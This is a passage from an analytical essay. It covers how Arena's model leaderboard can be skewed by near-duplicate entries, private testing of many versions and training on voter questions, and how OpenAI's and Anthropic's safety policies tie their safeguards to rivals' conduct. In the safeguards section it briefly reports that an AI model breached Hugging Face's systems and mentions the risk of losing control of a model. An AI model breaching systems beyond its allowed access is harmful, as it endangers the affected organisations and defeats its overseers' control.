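Neither A nor B has changed. But A now has two opponents that nearly always beat it, and B has two that it nearly always beats. The new ratings put B 126 points ahead, which means B should win 67 per cent of its battles with A. In fact it wins 10 per cent. (Fitting the formula exactly to these percentages gives about 72 points instead of 63, which makes the prediction slightly worse.)

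The copy does no harm if the models' strengths form a consistent order. Suppose A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, B beats C at 2 to 1, and A beats C at 4 to 1. Ratings spaced 120 points apart then predict all three results correctly. If somebody enters a copy of C, A wins four fifths of its battles against it and B wins two thirds, as the ratings predict, so the gaps between the ratings stay the same. Plain win percentages would change, with A's rising from 73 to 76 per cent and B's from 50 to 56, because each has gained a weak opponent.

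Balduzzi and colleagues give the general condition. Ratings can reproduce all the win probabilities if and only if, for every three models,

log(pₐᵦ/pᵦₐ) + log(pᵦ꜀/p꜀ᵦ) + log(p꜀ₐ/pₐ꜀) = 0

where pₐᵦ is the probability that A beats B, and so on. In other words, the odds around every loop must multiply to 1. In the consistent example they are 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1. In the circle they are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

Real programs can beat one another in a circle. In records of matches between Go programs, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70 per cent of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60 per cent of the time. Ordinary ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

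Chat models could beat one another in a circle because users want different things. Suppose a third of users ask about coding and prefer A to B to C, a third want help with writing and prefer B to C to A, and a third ask about mathematics and prefer C to A to B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If these were the only models on the leaderboard, adding an identical copy of C would put B 58 points ahead of A.

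On a large leaderboard, one copy matters much less. If A has 100 opponents of roughly its own strength, adding a second C lowers A's rating by only about 1 point, though twenty extra copies would lower it by nearly 20. Near-copies are fairly common. For example, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard in July 2026 under two settings, "high" and "max". Accidental damage seems more likely than sabotage, because developers have ordinary reasons to list a model under more than one setting, and using copies to hurt a particular rival would require knowing which models beat it more often than their ratings predict.

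Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a way of rating models that copies can't affect. It is based on a game in which two players each choose a mixture of models to compete, and it uses a mixture that no other can beat on average. In the circle, that mixture is one third of each model. With a second C, it is one third A, one third B and one sixth each of the two Cs, because the copies split C's third. The method rates every model by its average log odds of beating this mixture, and all four correctly get 0.

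If the models form a consistent order, the best mixture contains only the strongest model, so Nash averaging rates every model by how it does against that one. This makes the ratings harsh. They are also rather unstable, because a small change in the results can remove a model from the mixture altogether, which is a drawback when votes are noisy. Arena still uses Bradley-Terry and reweights the votes so that the ratings don't depend on how often each model is compared, but two copies of a model would presumably still count as two opponents.

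### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

A developer can also raise its ranking without affecting any opponent, by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this was happening on a large scale. The researchers gathered records of 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models entered under code names.

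*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 model versions that Meta tested privately on Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images was included. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories. Its conference abstract adds that one unnamed developer tested 27 versions before publishing a model that came second.

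Even if all 27 versions are equally good, their ratings will differ because each depends on a limited number of votes from people who happened to ask particular questions. If the errors in these ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 will be on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value.

When a model plays opponents of about its own strength, the standard error of its rating after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated of 27 equally strong versions would be rated about 22 points too high on average. The table gives the average gain from luck alone.

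| Votes per version | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

A model with a 22-point lead over another wins about 53 per cent of their battles instead of 50. Few users would notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them.

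Luck in a model's score can affect that model alone, as a broken freezer affects only one ice-cream driver. Such luck usually averages out, but not if a developer can choose which of 27 scores to publish. Selective publication therefore inflates the developer's own score, and comparison with other models doesn't correct this. Leaving the model's own score out of the peer average wouldn't help, and neither would a rating system that resists the effects of adding copies of a model.

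In practice, the versions differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If the true ratings of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 11, the version with the highest score will appear about 46 points above the average. About 35 of those points will reflect real quality, and the other 11 will be luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is slightly too large for luck alone to explain.

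The paper's simulations of the gain are less useful. It gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from testing 10 in another. A 100-point gain from 10 versions would require the ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65, six times the standard error after 1,000 votes. If the versions do differ that much, nearly all of the gain would come from real differences between them.

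But a version that really does better with Arena's voters isn't necessarily more useful. When Llama 4 came out, the leaderboard listed a version that Meta had not released for download. Arena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference".

### Training on the voters' questions

Each battle sends a user's question to two developers' models. A developer that runs its own model can keep every question the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for a 20 per cent sample. Developers also collect more questions by entering more versions or by having their models appear more often.

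Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7 per cent. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of the battles on its busiest day. For Reka, a small company, the highest figure was 3.3 per cent.

Old questions are useful to developers because people repeat them. About 7 per cent of the questions asked in December 2024 were asked again, word for word, in January 2025. To measure how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, where an AI judge compared its answers with those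 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's share of wins more than doubled, while its general knowledge declined slightly. Such training distorts the developer's own score but doesn't affect any other model. The experiment shows that developers could gain a lot from training on the data, but not how many have done so.

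### Retired opponents and changing questions

Arena can change the comparison by retiring models, a little like the chicken company that decides which chicks each grower gets. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as retired in practice because Arena had cut their battles to nearly zero, while Arena's official list had 47. By their count, 80 per cent of proprietary models were retired, against 87 to 89 per cent of those with open weights or fully open source code, a noticeable but not enormous difference.

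Retiring old models can distort the ranking when users start asking different kinds of question, because the models' relative strengths may change and a retired model's record covers only the questions asked while it was active. The share of questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024.

Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first task but only 20 per cent on the second. Most battles used the first task in the first half of the simulation and the second task afterwards. If D was removed halfway through, B's rating still counted its early wins over D but not the losses it would have had later. Removing D changed the order of all four models, with B and C ranked too high and A and D too low.

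In an extreme case, retirements could split the leaderboard into groups of models with no battles between them. The votes then contain no information about how one group compares with another.

These problems make the ranking less accurate, but they hardly change a developer's incentive to build a good model. Developers don't cause these changes in the comparison, and a developer might gain or lose from a model's retirement without having done anything.

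Because Arena reweights the votes, appearing in more battles shouldn't raise a model's rating, but it makes the rating more precise and gives the developer more questions to train on.

### Arena's reply

Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard and felt that Arena had been showing one of them too rarely. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other customers.

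Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, so nobody can simply report the highest score from testing. Willison objected that a developer can choose which model to release by looking at the scores. Arena then answered the paper in more detail.

Arena rejected the claim that private testing can add 100 points because the simulation behind it used an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. Both statements are reasonable, since the table above gives 14 points for the same case and luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to later ones. If a version gains 22 points from luck in its first 1,000 votes and then gets 2,000 new ones, its rating will be only about 7 points too high. But a developer gets most of its publicity on the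 day of release, before those new votes arrive.

Arena argued that any larger gain must come from real improvement, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This argument holds if Arena's voters want what other users want, which is the point in dispute.

Arena replied that the difference between the model's two scores, 1052 and 1069, is noise because the margins of error overlap. The difference is consistent with noise, since two equal models with standard errors of 11 points will differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time. But Singh and colleagues chose identical models to show how much noise a developer could select from, so both sides are describing the same result.

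The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8 per cent for these models' share of the leaderboard and put it at 40.9 per cent. The published paper reports 8.9 per cent for *fully* open-source models and 29.7 per cent for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6 per cent.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer may test as many versions as Arena has room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of Cohere's models were entered for the study. Singh and colleagues inferred from the pattern of testing that only some developers knew they could enter several versions. If so, the rule didn't help the other developers, even though it applied to them too.

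The paper called the policy "unstated", but Arena replied that it had published one in March 2024. That policy, from LMSYS (2024), the organisation then behind the leaderboard, described anonymous testing of unreleased models, with private results and the option to withdraw. In the same reply, Arena promised that an updated policy would state explicitly that developers can test several versions of a model, which suggests that the 2024 policy did not.

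Arena objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's rankings. That figure describes models in general, and the correlation could be weaker for a model trained on Arena's questions, so the doubling of wins probably shouldn't be read as a forecast for the real leaderboard.

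Arena said that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, and that the largest companies often have several of these models.

### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including scores for private versions, and to limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. As of late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out its rules, required neither. Developers may test several versions "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena shares the results with them privately.

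Other parts of the criticism did lead to changes. In September 2025, Arena began labeling a model's score as preliminary if the developer had tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The label stays until enough new votes have come in. Arena had first proposed it only for developers who tested more than ten versions in parallel. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles.

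A model can appear on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested version is identical to the release version. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This should prevent a repeat of what happened with Llama 4.

Arena requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available, and at least a fifth of battles to be between two public models. Public models normally have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The October version no longer mentions this, but its wording still allows it.

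Readers can see from the preliminary label that a score may fall, but not how many versions the developer tried. Willison asked for a footnote with that number and the other versions' scores. With just the number of versions, a reader could estimate how much of the score was luck, using a calculation like the one in the table.

### One fixed opponent

An evaluator can compare every model with the same reference model, as Singh and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instead of with the rest of the field. The reference model never changes, so no developer can affect it, which meets Baker's condition exactly. Copies and retirements of other models don't affect the results, and a developer can't pick a weak opponent as a chief executive might pick weak peers.

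But the choice of reference can still greatly affect the ranking. In the rock-paper-scissors example, if C is the reference, B wins 90 per cent of its battles and A wins 10 per cent, so B looks far better than A, even though A beats B nine times out of ten. If the models had a consistent order of strengths, any reference would rank them the same way.

The reference also becomes less useful as models improve, because a comparison is more informative when either side could win. Once models beat the reference 98 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs about 13 times as many comparisons to measure their strength as precisely as when they won half. The evaluator then has to choose a stronger reference, and scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

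A developer can also inflate its own score against a fixed opponent. On 500 questions, the win rate of a model as good as the reference has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions and their random errors were independent, the best score would be about 4.5 points too high. A fixed set of questions is also easier to train on than a changing one.

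Adding a near-copy of a task can change the ranking even on fixed tests, where models have no opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three models that average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a slight variation of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, so the worst model becomes the best. Whoever chooses the tasks can therefore decide the winner, perhaps without meaning to.

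Human votes are slow to collect, so evaluators who use a reference model often have another language model pick the better answer. This judge may be related to one of the models being compared, for instance because the same company made both or because one was trained on the other's answers. If the judge prefers answers that resemble its own, related models will score too high. A judge that picks a related model over an equally good rival 55 per cent of the time raises that model's score by 35 points on Arena's scale. That is more than a developer would gain through luck by picking the highest-scoring of 27 versions. Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of luck but doesn't reduce the judge's bias.

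Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI model to judge a Cohere model against a Meta model, so the judge was not obviously related to either one. This is harder to arrange on a leaderboard that includes every large developer. An evaluator could use judge models from several companies and ignore each one's verdicts on its own company's models.

Human voters can show a similar bias. In 2026, Arena began turning some conversations with one model into battles between two. It found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that gave the earlier answers, perhaps because voters were already familiar with its style. In May, Arena added two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, one to account for this advantage and one for voters' tendency to prefer the answer on the left. An evaluator using an AI judge could make a similar correction, but would first have to measure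 how much the judge favours models related to it, which requires some comparisons that an unrelated judge has already decided.

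## AI safety requirements that depend on what rivals do

Before a company can put a new AI model on a leaderboard, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published policies on this, and the requirements each company sets for itself depend partly on what its rivals do.

The developer is the agent, and the public is closest to being the principal, because it would suffer most if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The peer benchmark is the risk that rivals already accept. These safety policies are voluntary, so the developer also writes the rule it is judged by.

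### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what is already available:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anyone build a weapon, and that this creates a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year. If a second company releases an equally unguarded model, the chance might rise only to 2.2 per cent, because most people who wanted such help could already get it. The second model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, but it would have been 2 points if that model had come first.

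This calculation has the same form as the difference reward for warehouse robots, which gives each of two robots full credit when both are needed to lift a crate. But either of the two models is enough to cause most of the harm, so each company can correctly say that withdrawing only its own model would achieve very little, even though withdrawing both would remove the whole 2.2 per cent.

The argument that a company adds little risk when its rivals already pose the same risk is weaker for accidents than for misuse. Criminals can switch from one company's model to another's, whereas an accident at one company doesn't replace an accident at the other. If two companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 3.96 per cent, so the second company adds nearly as much risk as the first.

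### The case for taking rivals into account

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues in its introduction that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry, and the world might end up less safe.

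In the example, holding back the second model prevents only 0.2 points of risk. Suppose a careful company that releases it keeps enough influence to get the rival to adopt safeguards that cut the total risk by 0.3 points. The release then lowers the chance of a disaster from 2 to 1.9 per cent. The argument is sound if the figures are right, but the company estimates its own influence, and a high estimate justifies a release that earns it money.

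GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another argument for the change. Under Anthropic's older policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability level could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave the company a reason not to declare it, and failing to do so could have misled the public about the risk.

### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development if the model is Critical.

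The section headed "Marginal risk" allows an exception. If another company develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. Then it must meet three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
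- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted a sentence that ends "we may adjust our requirements". The quoted sentence doesn't include the conditions for an adjustment, which are in the next sentence of OpenAI's announcement of the policy.

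Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. A group of senior staff judges whether a release's safeguards are good enough, and one of the four things it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this step, so a rival's careless release could influence a decision without any formal adjustment.

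In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and a different model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by mid-November, so the 2025 clause is still the latest available.

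### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its policy. The wording described here is from version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table follows from the other three rows but is not in the appendix.

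| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
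| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has or will soon have a highly capable model, and at least one such competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The second and third commitments can make Anthropic more careful when its rivals are, so depending on rivals doesn't always mean lowering a standard. But a single careless competitor is enough to cancel the second, so the benchmark is in effect the least careful rival rather than the average. A large peer group protects against sabotage when a chief executive's pay depends on an average, but here it makes the second commitment less likely to apply. If each competitor independently has an 80 per cent chance of being careful, all of them are careful 33 per cent of the time when there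 are five, and 11 per cent when there are ten.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The actual commitment is weaker in one respect, because it can lapse when a competitor is merely close to developing such a model. However, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix doesn't require it. It also promises that, whatever its rivals do, its protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons will stay at least as strong as they are now.

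OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have opposite defaults when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI may not relax its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has been careless. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful, so it may go ahead if it is unsure. The difference matters because developers keep many of their plans secret. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

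If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

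The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between developers harder. That would be a serious problem even by Anthropic's own reasoning, because if no company can safely hold back alone, companies need to be able to make promises their rivals believe. In a second post, thezvi adds that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company.

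### Ten releases that all pass

Suppose two developers, A and B, take turns releasing models. A release passes if it adds no more than one unit of risk to the level already accepted, which starts at 10.

| Release | Developer | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | B | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | B | 13 | 14 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | B | 19 | 20 |

After ten releases the accepted level has risen by ten units, although every release passed.

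Before its second release, A compares itself with B's model, which is at 12. B reached 12 by adding one unit to A's 11, so A's first release raised the level that A uses to judge its second. This happens even though A leaves its own earlier model out, as in a leave-one-out comparison. OpenAI also counts only other companies' models in its baseline, which doesn't remove any influence that its own releases have on those companies.

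If A had only matched the current level each time, the ten releases would have raised it by five units instead of ten, even without B holding back. But if B had been going to reach 20 whatever A did, A's restraint would have prevented none of the increase.

Baker's condition holds only if a developer's releases don't affect how much risk its rivals accept. That is doubtful, though companies that rely on marginal risk usually assume it. OpenAI says in its framework that it drew partly on Meta's policy in setting its criteria for which dangers to track, and that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic hopes to improve the industry partly by setting an example. If that works, rivals may well follow bad examples too.

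### What the conditions would prevent

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than the rule in the example. If A and B each had to stay more protective than the other, they couldn't keep taking turns relaxing their safeguards. But if a third developer with no such rule released a model with very weak safeguards, A and B could still relax theirs until they were only slightly stronger than the third developer's.

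A company can have better safeguards than its rival and still create more risk if its model is more capable. Suppose that risk is a model's danger multiplied by the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards. If the rival's model has a danger of 100 and lets 10 per cent through, its risk is 10. If the company's newer model has a danger of 150 and lets 8 per cent through, its risk is 12.

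OpenAI's requirement not to increase the overall risk meaningfully should prevent this, but whether it does depends largely on the starting point for the comparison. If a company measures each increase from the risk at the time, it might judge that 5 per cent isn't meaningful, but ten such increases would raise the risk by 63 per cent.

The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly would let outsiders add up the steps, though it doesn't limit the risk. Anthropic's disclosure rules could help in the same way. Neither policy limits the total, so outsiders would have to act on it.

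### Fixed dates and ceilings

If the reference in the example stayed fixed at 10, every release could go up to 11, but none could reach 12. Medicare's forecasts and a fixed opponent for language models work similarly, because no agent can change them.

Both companies already use baselines from fixed dates to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, and how much it speeds up AI research compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A company therefore can't call a model harmless just because its rivals' latest models can do the same things. But these baselines apply only to the model's capabilities. OpenAI's clause still lets it consider rivals' conduct when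 deciding which safeguards the model needs.

A fixed date has two other weaknesses. If the risks from separate models add up, ten models that are each one unit above the 2021 level together add ten units of risk. And if a rival has already made dangerous help freely available, a company may have to maintain expensive safeguards that prevent very little harm, which is the problem the clauses were meant to solve.

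The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a test of whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The protection such a test gives depends on whether the reference changes. Suppose evaluators can't detect an increase in risk of less than 2 per cent. If the reference is permanent, a model that passes can be at most about 2 per cent riskier than the reference. If each model that passes becomes the reference for the next, ten models could raise the risk by 22 per cent without anyone noticing. Even a developer with no rivals could do this with its own models.

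An absolute ceiling of 12 on the total would stop the climb, because the third release in the example would fail however much risk rivals had accepted. But A and B would each want to release first, before the other used up the allowance. And if only A had agreed to the ceiling, B could use up the whole allowance and keep releasing, while A would have to stop.

A ceiling on each company's own risk avoids that problem, and it satisfies Baker's condition because a company can't change the ceiling through its own actions. Anthropic's older policy was roughly such a ceiling. Under it, the company had to accept the disadvantages of caution even if its rivals were not cautious, and it had to decide for itself when its risk had reached a dangerous level.

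Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe precisely, so in practice a ceiling on it would have to be a requirement to show that a model is safe enough. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers have to show this and whether their case is adequate. If those third parties had authority over all the leading developers and didn't relax the standard when one developer fell short, no developer could move the benchmark by taking more risk. This is probably the best of the remedies, but a company can't adopt it alone.

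### Whether anyone has used these clauses

OpenAI is not known to have relaxed its safeguards because of a rival. If it had used the clause as written, it would have had to say so publicly, but it would be harder to tell whether rivals' models had influenced its ordinary release decisions.

OpenAI's best-known changes in 2026 tightened its safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, it introduced stricter controls and more security testing, and kept its largest planned training run of a certain kind on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. But OpenAI was responding to its own failures, so this is weak evidence of what it would do if a competitor lowered its safety standards.

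In the July version of its policy, Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". On 10 November 2026, it announced in a financial filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and that it doesn't think its newest released model has met the threshold. The first commitment in the table could therefore soon apply, if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The filing doesn't show that Anthropic has such a lead, or that it has used a rival's conduct to justify going ahead.
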